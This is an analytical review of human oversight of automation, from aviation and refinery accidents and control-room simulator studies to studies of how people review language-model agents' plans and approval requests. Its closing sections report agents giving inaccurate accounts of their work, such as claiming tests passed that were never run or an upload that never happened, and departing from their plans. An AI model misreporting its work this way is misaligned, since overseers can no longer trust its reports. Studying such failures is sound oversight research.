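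The airline and the investigators agreed on more in the Asiana case. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to keep a safe speed. But the aviation news service AIN (2014) reports that the airline also blamed inconsistent autothrottle logic and a low-speed alert that came too late, and asked for changes to the cockpit. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent first in its probable cause. It listed the complexity of the automation and poor descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors, and recommended simpler designs as well as better training. *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that board member Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot, noted that the autothrottle had confused other pilots too and questioned whether their training had covered its limitations.

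Companies have an interest in these arguments, since BP could be liable for its equipment and Asiana for its pilots. But there is also real disagreement about what counts as a cause. The CSB quotes the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The board criticised investigations that stop once they have found the broken part and the person closest to it. Such investigations lead to repairs and retraining but leave in place the conditions that produced the error.

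Training alone looks like a weak remedy for HOLD, because even instructors had misunderstood it. At Texas City, a better screen alone would still have left an exhausted operator running three units with unreliable instruments. A display that calculates the balance helps an operator who never learned to do it, but the operator still has to learn what a growing imbalance means.

### The limits of accident evidence

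The 777 had flown since 1995 without a fatal accident, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. Crews must have used HOLD safely on many flights, but nobody appears to have counted those flights or the times when a crew misread the mode and recovered.

Texas City comes closest to having a count of how often operators used the same display without a disaster. If the control screens were the same throughout, the 19 earlier start-ups and the fatal one give one disaster in 20, or 5%. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Even that range is unreliable, because the disaster both prompted the count and ended it. The earlier start-ups were also not all successes for the display, since an operator can misread a display many times before anyone is hurt. The CSB found that most of them involved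 high liquid levels in the tower, and that the unit's vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents.

It is also hard to know whether a different display would have prevented an accident. The effect of a change to the automation itself can be easier to estimate. NTSB investigator Roger Cox estimated that if the automatic protection had worked in HOLD, it would probably have increased thrust 20 seconds before impact, which "may have prevented the accident". He could base this estimate on the aircraft's recorded speed and known engine performance. Investigators cannot make a similar calculation for a clearer label, because its effect depends on whether a busy pilot would have read it and what he would have done next.

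An earlier incident makes the effect of the Three Mile Island light uncertain as well. The engineer Jack Devanney writes on his blog that the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had no direct indication of the valve's position and also assumed that it had closed, so operators may make this assumption even without a misleading light. The light could still have made the assumption harder to abandon, but two incidents at different plants are not enough to tell.

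Hindsight affects these accounts too, and the reports give no way to measure how much. The table of liquid levels at Texas City makes the danger look obvious, but the operators never saw its last column, which investigators calculated afterwards. When pressure in the tower rose at 12:41, the crew thought the bottom of the tower was overheating, as it had in previous start-ups. That was reasonable given what they knew, but a reader who knows the tower was full can easily see the pressure rise as a missed warning.

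The same problem affects judgements about the operators' state of mind. The CSB argued that fatigue had probably made the crew fixate on the pressure instead of looking for its cause. But a rested crew might have done so too, given the same screens, falling level reading and silent alarm. Only an experiment with both rested and tired crews could separate the effect of fatigue from that of the display.

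## What simulator experiments found

Some simulator experiments test displays of a plant's state, such as ecological interfaces. Others test agent transparency by varying how much an interface shows about an automated system's actions, plans or assumptions.

### Ecological displays in a nuclear control room

Vicente and Rasmussen meant ecological interfaces to help with unanticipated faults, so a fair test has to include unfamiliar ones. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes such a test, in which six licensed crews used a full-scale simulator of the type of nuclear plant they worked in. Many laboratory studies and a study of licensed operators in a petrochemical simulator had already reported benefits from ecological displays. But earlier studies of power plants had used students,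 and the nuclear industry had not widely adopted the approach.

Each crew consisted of a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern only the person running that side. The researchers compared three displays:

- **Traditional:** an on-screen version of the plant's original wall panels, drawn as a diagram of the equipment.
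- **Advanced:** the same diagrams, with small trend graphs and some graphics that combine several readings.
- **Ecological:** graphics based on an analysis of the plant's functions, including its flows of mass and energy.

Alarms looked the same on all three interfaces. After seven hours of training, each crew worked through six scenarios over two days. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. Each scenario had a detection phase of five to ten minutes and a mitigation phase that usually lasted 30 to 40 minutes. A process expert watched the operators and gave them up to three points for each action on a list experts had prepared beforehand.

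The table shows whether the display affected the scores, alone or in combination with the type of fault and the phase. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Effect tested | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Display × type of fault | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Display × phase | 8.09 | < 0.01 |
| Display × type of fault × phase | 6.08 | 0.02 |

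Averaged over all the scenarios, the choice of display made no significant difference. The ecological displays had a marked advantage only when operators were detecting faults that the procedures did not cover. This three-way effect accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. Lau and colleagues had expected the advantage to continue while operators dealt with those faults, but it did not.

One possible reason is that alarms had sounded by then, so operators with the traditional display also knew that something was wrong. The example vessel's 320 W of missing heat would not set off a temperature alarm, so an ecological display should help most with problems like this one. After noticing the problem, the operator must still decide whether to stop the pump or add coolant, which takes knowledge that a picture of the heat balance does not provide.

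The evidence for this pattern is thin. Each crew used each display once with each type of fault, so the main finding rests on six runs with the ecological display. The analysis also tested seven effects, which would give about a 30% chance of at least one false positive if none of the effects were real and the tests were independent. The finding is more credible because theory had predicted that unfamiliar faults would show the largest benefit.

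The scoring could have influenced the result in either direction. The expert scored the crews as they worked and so could probably see which display they were using. Lau and colleagues argue that one rater is enough because different raters tend to agree, but raters who share expectations could agree and still be biased. The researchers also adjusted the scores for operators' reported workload, which appeared to be lower with both newer displays than with the traditional one. If a display helps people partly by making the work easier, this adjustment removes some of its measured benefit.

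### Showing what automation is doing

An ecological display shows the process, but operators also need to know what the automation is doing to it. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested whether displaying this information helps licensed nuclear crews perform better. In the first two of three experiments, the display showed the workings of automation that acts on individual components, such as interlocks, controllers and protections, and this appeared to improve performance. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and separate agent displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not reappear.

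These results support showing operators of a self-driving laboratory that an interlock has stopped the dosing pump. They give less support to a window that describes what the language model is doing. An interlock has one condition and one effect, and a designer can show both beside the pump. When an agent works through a procedure, the operator has to follow a sequence of actions and compare it with the plant. However, the third experiment used both a different kind of automation and a separate display for it, so either difference could explain the missing benefit.

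Showing operators more of the automation can also do harm. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite a 2009 experiment at the Halden research centre's control-room laboratory in Norway, in which visible automation overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. Skraaning and colleagues also point out that "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. In human-factors research, it means people can see into the automation, while in fields such as remote control it means they can see through the automation to the task, as if the automation were not there.

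Hiding automation works well in some cases. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without the driver having to follow what it does. But Boeing also hid MCAS, software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down, and left it out of the flight crew manual. In two fatal accidents, faulty sensor data activated MCAS, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not understand.

The two cases suggest that a designer can hide automation only if people will not have to take over when it fails. The example vessel's interlock does not meet that condition, because after it stops the pump, someone still has to decide what to do about the unreacted reagent.

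### Plans for unmanned vehicles

Most experiments on the transparency of plans come from military research. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency. Mercado and colleagues report that people performed better with more transparency, without a higher workload or slower responses. Previous research had found that transparency improved performance and the calibration of trust, but also increased workload and slowed responses.

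*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) similarly reports from two studies that transparency helped performance and did not have to increase workload. Participants trusted the agent more as the interface showed more, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise their trust further. This seems reasonable, because learning how uncertain a forecast is gives someone no particular reason to trust the forecaster more.

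Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the three-level transparency model and were less convinced:

| Outcome | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, sometimes did not follow the levels |
| Workload | Mostly weak or non-significant effects; large ones on only some measures |
| Trust | Sometimes clear gains; in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, only in certain blocks of trials |
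| Situation awareness | Not reported in several studies; small effects in one and none in another |

They conclude that the evidence does not validate the model. They say that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different interfaces, and that a better test would include a baseline group.

Later experiments used a simpler task, in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which vehicle to send. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time and perceived workload. Some participants also received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make their decisions more accurate. Adding "please review carefully" to a laboratory's approval screen would probably not help much either.

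In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants were less accurate when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Transparency helped overall, but it did not offset the effect of the shorter deadline. Showing operators the plan earlier may therefore help more than adding detail to it. The example vessel's dosing step could wait in a queue for approval while the previous step is still running.

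*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that participants verified the automation less and decided faster when it was more transparent, and counts both as benefits. Less checking is dangerous, however, if the screen looks thorough but doesn't give people what they need to judge the advice. When the missions carried a higher risk, participants checked more and reported a higher workload, but they also became better at rejecting wrong advice. Some of the workload that designers try to remove may therefore come from catching errors.

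### The information behind a recommendation

Operators can judge a recommendation better after seeing the conditions it depends on. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this with online participants who had to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Each participant studied six charts of a proposed trajectory and made an initial decision. A scripted "AI Mission Computer" then gave its recommendation, and the participant made a final decision.

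A control group saw only the charts. The other participants first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere, and some of them also had to answer questions about this information. Ninety people worked with an adviser that was always right, and another 90 with one that was right 60% of the time. After six practice rounds, each person made ten decisions.

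Before people saw the perfect adviser's recommendation, their own decisions matched it, and so were right, 80% to 95% of the time if they had seen the context and 60% to 85% of the time if they had not. After they saw the recommendation, average agreement was about 90% whether or not they had seen the context. The difference in understanding no longer showed, because people who understood less could do equally well by following the adviser.

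The unreliable adviser exposed the difference. When its recommendation was wrong, participants with more context were less likely to agree with it in the end (F(2,82) = 8.115, p = 0.0006). Their agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40%. If someone accepted all the good advice and 40% of the bad, they would be right in

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%

of cases, against 60% for someone who always followed the adviser. But they would still approve two bad landings in every five.

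Participants who were given the context reported more effort and mental demand. They didn't report significantly less trust in the unreliable adviser, although they rejected more of its bad advice. Srivastava and colleagues describe the method as calibrating trust, but participants' decisions are better evidence of this than the trust they reported.

The context people saw in the experiment was also unusually helpful, because it included the weather and the unreliable adviser failed in particular weather conditions. Designers of real systems do not know in advance which information will expose a mistake. A current cooling load of 92% would help an operator reject the dosing step, but it would not reveal that the language model had confused two bottles.

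Some participants also had to mark each trajectory chart "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe" before deciding. This had no significant effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. A laboratory that makes operators tick a box beside every line of a plan may also gain little, especially if the plan's description leaves out the problem. Srivastava and colleagues asked everyone for an initial decision before showing the recommendation, so their experiment cannot show whether deciding first made people more independent.

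Later work suggests that context and recommendations work better together. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. A recommendation gives operators a specific decision to check against the displayed conditions, so they don't have to work one out themselves.

Operators can also learn what a decision aid takes into account before they start using it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified ship collision-avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. In their first experiment, participants whose instructions explained which features of the situation the aid considered followed it more and performed better. In the second experiment, showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation on the screen brought no benefit.

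The first result supports Lyons's proposal to teach operators during training how a robot reaches its decisions. But complying with the aid more often improves performance only if its advice is better than what people would have decided without it.

### AI guidance in a chemical control room

The simulated formaldehyde plant used by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, is closer to the example vessel than a Mars probe is. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. They had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three equipment failures, in one of four groups:

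| Group | Alarms | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | Procedures on paper |
| 2 | Prioritised | Procedures on paper |
| 3 | Prioritised | Procedures on screen |
| 4 | Prioritised | Procedures on screen and AI suggestions |

People in group 1 reacted more slowly than the others and sometimes followed the wrong procedure, because they could not tell which alarm mattered most. In group 4, many participants preferred the ordinary procedures to the AI. Some used the AI only when they had too little time to follow a procedure properly, and they then also had the least time to check its suggestions.

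Some participants tried to follow the procedure and the AI together. The two sources largely repeated each other, but participants sometimes thought the sources conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. A laboratory could have the same problem if it shows a language model's plan next to its standard operating procedure. It could avoid this by showing a single list of steps and marking where the plan departs from the procedure.

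Amazu and colleagues also saw people miss the AI's suggestions, skip crucial steps while using them, and forget to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion. A missing acknowledgement in a usage log therefore does not necessarily mean that the operator disagreed.

Small features of the screen also caused trouble. The buttons for closing a window and shutting down the plant were both blue, and one participant pressed the shutdown button by mistake. Some procedures did not state how long to wait after an action, so participants were tempted to act again too soon. This gap would be serious for the example vessel, whose temperature may take many minutes to respond. A display could show the operator when to expect an effect.

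In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, but other alarms kept distracting all of them. Reducing the number of alarms might therefore work better than telling people to ignore some of them.

These observations suggest specific problems that a designer can look for in other tests. They do not show how much the AI helped or harmed performance, because they are not statistical comparisons between the groups.

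### Adjusting the detail to the operator

If extra information helps people at some times and overloads them at others, software could vary the amount it shows. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) tried this in a simulated search of buildings that might contain gunmen. A robot surveyed each building. At the lowest level of transparency, it reported only whether it had found gunmen and whether it recommended light or heavy armour. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed.

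Heavy armour made each search take seven seconds. Light armour reduced this to three, but meeting gunmen in light armour cost another 20 seconds. If p is the chance of gunmen, light armour is the faster choice on average when

3 + 20p < 7, or p < 20%.

The danger bar could therefore help people judge a doubtful recommendation, but reading it took time.

Akash and colleagues modelled trust and workload as hidden states, each either low or high. Their software inferred trust from whether a person followed the advice, and workload from how long the person took to respond. It then chose the level of transparency for the next recommendation. The researchers compared three policies of this kind with an aid that never adapted, and concluded that adjusting transparency in this way can optimise the performance of the person and the machine together.

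Adapting displays in this way is risky for plan approval. The model assumes that trust affects only compliance and that workload affects only response time. But an operator may take longer over a plan because it looks wrong, and the software could mistake the delay for overload and hide the detail the operator needs. The experiment counted an injury as a 20-second delay, so the software could weigh injuries against reading time. A laboratory that adapts its displays would need to keep safety-relevant details visible, such as a changed interlock setting.

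### Why the results conflict

Researchers use the word "transparency" for quite different additions to a display. Sorting the clearer results by what people were given makes them look less contradictory:

| What people were given | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of interlocks, controllers and protections | Skraaning and Jamieson, first two | Better performance |
| Activity of an agent carrying out procedures | Skraaning and Jamieson, third | No repeat of the benefit |
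| Conditions behind a recommendation | Srivastava and colleagues | Less agreement with wrong advice |
| Explanation of what the aid considers | Pharmer and colleagues, first | Better performance |
| The aid's confidence in its advice | Pharmer and colleagues, second | No benefit |

Information seems to help operators most when they can compare it with something else they know. They can compare "this plan assumes a cooling load of 70%" with the current reading, but they can do little more with "confidence: 87%" than decide whether to believe it. This pattern comes from a handful of experiments with different tasks, so it is still a hypothesis for designers to test.

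The participants differ too. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis of automation included anyone other than students. One of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. In a later paper (2020), they argue that predictions drawn from such studies have weak support in complex work, and describe a test of those predictions with licensed nuclear crews.

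Students may gain more than experienced operators from a display that supplies knowledge the operators already have, and may adapt to it more easily because they have no old habits to unlearn. Experts are harder to recruit, so studies with them tend to be smaller, and a study with six crews can easily miss a real effect. Some experiments include more professionals. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings.

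Studies also disagree because they measure different outcomes. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review of safety-critical fields, treat understanding, workload and performance as separate questions. Many experiments also measure trust, and a display can do well on trust and badly on safety. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 90 are good and 10 are dangerous, and operators review them with two displays:

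| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 90 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| Dangerous plans accepted | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All plans accepted | 98% | 87% |
| Correct decisions | 92% | 91% |

Operators using Display A let through eight dangerous plans, compared with three for Display B. Those using Display B rejected six more good plans, but a laboratory might still be able to run these after a second look. Display A nevertheless appears better if researchers count correct decisions or use acceptance as a sign of trust. Researchers studying safety therefore have to report separately how often people stopped bad plans and how often they accepted good ones.

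### What simulators leave out

Lau and colleagues' crews faced six faults in two days, each within minutes of the start. An operator in a working laboratory might supervise hundreds of uneventful runs before a serious fault occurs. By then, the operator may look at the screen only when an alarm sounds, so a display that helps attentive people detect silent faults would be less likely to work. None of these experiments followed operators through months of such monitoring.

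Experiments also need errors to happen often enough to study. Srivastava and colleagues' unreliable adviser was wrong in 40% of cases, so people had good reason to doubt it. If a planner were wrong once in 100 plans, about 90% of ten-plan sessions would contain no errors, and researchers would need about 4,000 plans to see 40 errors. Operators who had approved 99 good plans in a row might also treat the next one quite differently from those who had just seen several bad ones.

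Refusing a plan in a simulator has few consequences. In a laboratory, it might waste a day of equipment time or spoil an expensive sample, and the operator might have to explain the decision to a colleague. People may therefore approve doubtful plans more readily at work than in a simulator.

A short experiment can underestimate a new display. The nuclear operators had seven hours to learn the ecological displays, whereas the traditional displays reproduced panels from the type of plant where the operators worked. With months of practice, they might have used the ecological displays better, including after the alarms sounded.

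Finally, researchers have to program a fault before a simulator can produce it. The "unanticipated" faults in the nuclear study were ones that the plant's procedures did not cover, but the people who wrote the scenarios knew about them. A stricter test would have one team design the display and another choose the faults without telling the designers. Even then, the simulator could produce only faults that its model of the plant allowed.

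## How people review the plans of language-model agents

In most of the simulator experiments, the automation recommended one choice at a time, in a format its designers had fixed. A language-model agent instead writes a plan in ordinary sentences, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a pump controller, and then writes a report on what it did. The reviewer therefore reads the agent's own account of its plans and actions.

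Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. Experiments usually test one or two of these.

### Plausible plans with mistakes in them

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people recruited online worked with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old by 2026. For each of six everyday tasks, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action during execution, do both, or do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

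Three of the six original plans had flaws. These are the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the execution:

| Task | Original plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
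| Return flight | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so their trust hardly depended on a plan's quality. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure misled people. Their measure is somewhat harsh because it counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, even though the flawed credit card plan usually worked.

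The clearest case is the currency plan, which put both exchanges into one step. The assistant turned each step into a single action, so it always missed one of the exchanges. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan still read well. A laboratory plan could fail in the same way with the prudent-sounding line "increase the coolant flow and raise the dosing rate". Software that sends one command per line might raise the dosing rate without increasing the coolant flow. A chemist could approve the chemistry and miss this problem, because spotting it requires knowing how the software works.

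The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, an error nobody could have caught by reading the plan. Checking each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. Of the 121 people who could do so, 104 changed at least one plan. Editing raised the success rate for the currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged sound plans. Among those who did not supervise execution, editing lowered the success rate for the alarm from 95% to 75%. Taking part in planning made the work more demanding and frustrating, and did not improve people's judgement of which plans to trust. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

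The experiment shows that a plausible plan can mislead reviewers, but not how often it would mislead a trained operator. The participants were not spending their own money, and an operator can check a plan against instruments. Newer models also write better plans. Their mistakes may be rarer but harder to see, and the experiment does not show whether reviewers would catch more or fewer of them.

### Different ways of showing an agent's work

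*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an open-source interface that Microsoft Research built to study human oversight of agents. A person can edit the agent's plan before it starts, take over the browser while the agent works, and approve or refuse actions that the system flags as irreversible. The interface also records each action, with summaries and screenshots.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, that tested how well people find errors in such records. In the first, participants used the original interface to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices for an aquarium. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the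 six participants noticed.

One participant ordering a pizza read in the record that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the browser showed two. The record looked like a log but was partly the agent's descriptions of what had happened, so it could be wrong.

The second study compared three types of summary for finished tasks. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A "citation" summary described the result in sentences linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The specification took the longest to review, at nearly nine minutes on average.

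Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to errors that were easier to spot. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made the process easy to follow, but an agent can carry out a step badly even when the sequence of steps is sensible.

For the third study, the researchers built a specification into the full record, with links from each requirement to the supporting text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The paper's averages imply these counts:

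| Measure | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught no more errors than before, and were more confident when they missed one. The study had only 12 participants, so all of these differences are uncertain. A plausible cause of the higher confidence is the green tick that marked each requirement the agent's record described as met, even when the agent was wrong.

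People may check an agent's work better when they see its evidence rather than its description of the evidence. *HANSEL* (2026) presents an interface that reopens the web pages behind an agent's answer, restores the filters the agent used, and highlights the relevant passages. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four of them wrong, using either this interface or an ordinary chat window with source links. They submitted 46 correct answers out of 56 with the interface and 42 out of 56 with the chat window, a difference that could be due to chance. Their correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with the interface and 168 seconds with the chat window.

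A language model chose the highlighted passages, and reviewers judged 84% of them valid. The model sometimes treated its own reasoning as text on the page. It also had instructions to omit plans that the agent had abandoned. Omitting them makes an answer quicker to check, but laboratory operators may need to see them because an abandoned plan may have left reagent in a vessel.

These studies compare ways of reviewing finished work, which is a separate problem from stopping an agent in time. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. According to a later summary by other researchers, the strategy affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them. This favours preventing bad actions over relying on people to notice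 and repair them.

### What people approve in daily use

The largest sets of figures on approval come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models and a programming agent called Claude Code. The figures are about Anthropic's own product, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The company had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human review, because it was announcing that a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and risky ones, would replace most of the requests by default.

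The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people were careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A careful reviewer might approve 970, rejecting the 10 dangerous requests and another 20 that are harmless but unnecessary. Someone who rejects 30 at random also approves 970, but stops, on average, fewer than one dangerous request in every three such sets.

The approval rate also covers only the requests that people still saw. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Those choices are better evidence of how people regarded the requests than the approval rate is.

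To test how well people review permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, so adding human review as a second check would have raised the total to just under 90%.

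The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

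Anthropic also compared real sessions and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covered only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, a model graded the harm, and users had chosen which mode to use.

People responded differently to whole plans from Claude, rejecting 39% of them. They may read a plan more carefully than a single command, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting it may be how they ask for changes. Participants in a study by He and colleagues showed that people can change many plans and still miss the flaw that matters. A laboratory could reasonably ask people to approve plans instead of every command, and require separate approval only for exceptional steps such as a change to an interlock.

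### Automatic approval and interruption

Experienced users of Claude Code automatically approve its actions more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

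Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users did not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample that Claude itself classified, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had received enough help. To establish whether people were watching closely, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions people could have interrupted but did not.

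Interrupting works better in programming than it would in a laboratory, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while a chemist cannot remove a reagent from a reacting mixture. In a sample of nearly one million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The sample included a group of actions for moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, but Anthropic could not tell whether actions in its data were real or simulated.

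People were also less involved in difficult work, taking some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer. An agent can help by stopping to ask for clarification, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when the model recognises its own uncertainty, and a model that wrongly assumes a cooling load of 70% may not ask about it.

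### A plan as a prediction, a limit or an explanation

A line on an approval screen can have one of three relationships to what the agent does. The wording may be nearly identical:

| What the line is | Example | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "I will raise the dosing rate by 10%." | The model has proposed this step, but may do something else |
| Enforced limit | "The dosing rate cannot rise by more than 10%." | The software will block a larger increase, if the limit works and the agent cannot get round it |
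| Later explanation | "I raised the dosing rate by 10%, and the vessel stayed stable." | The model has described events this way, and the claim needs checking |

Most plans are predictions of what an agent will do. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a guide based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that people who give an agent a goal also give it room to decide how to pursue it. The agent may then have good reason to depart from its plan, such as when an instrument is unavailable.

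Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured such departures in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. In 2,646 of them, they could recover both a stated plan and a log of the agent's actions. They calculated divergence as

1 − (planned steps found in the log in the right order) / (all planned steps).

Suppose a laboratory agent plans to check the cooling load, raise the dosing rate, wait and take a sample. If it skips only the check, three of the four steps match and the divergence is 25%. Divergence averaged 36% in the coding sessions, and by a related count the agents never carried out 28% of their planned steps.

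These figures are rough. The researchers sorted actions into six broad types, so an agent that read the wrong file could still be counted as having done the planned reading. But the model that extracted the plans sometimes added steps that the agent had not stated, which would exaggerate the departures. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code, so departing from a plan is not in itself a sign of bad work. However, the measure gives every step equal weight, and in the laboratory example the skipped step is the only one that could have revealed the outdated cooling figure.

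A laboratory can limit an agent to its approved plan by having software block any command that the operator has not approved. The agent could still skip an approved step, such as a cooling check before dosing. To prevent that, the software would have to block the dosing command until the check had succeeded. The approval screen should mark the steps that have such a condition, because otherwise a reviewer might assume that every line is binding.

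Limits also differ in strength. The example vessel's interlock works regardless of what the planner writes, provided the planner cannot change its threshold. Anthropic's classifier has to recognize dangerous commands, and it missed 11% of them in the company's own test. It is a useful filter, but describing it to operators as a limit would overstate its reliability.

### The reliability of an agent's own account

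After an agent finishes, many users read only its closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that this message referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session included 59 actions and its closing message contained four claims. But the message gives reviewers little sign of what it leaves out. When a language model was given only the message and asked to reconstruct the types of action, it scored about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

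Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, although the log showed no upload. The equivalent in a laboratory would be a report that says "cooling confirmed adequate" without a reading from the coolant sensors.

It is hard to estimate how common such claims are. The researchers had a language model compare claims with logs when simple matching rules could not, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model judged 66 of the claims supported, but the human checker accepted only 36. These were harder cases, so the result is not an overall error rate, but it suggests that a laboratory should be wary of using one language model to confirm another's report.

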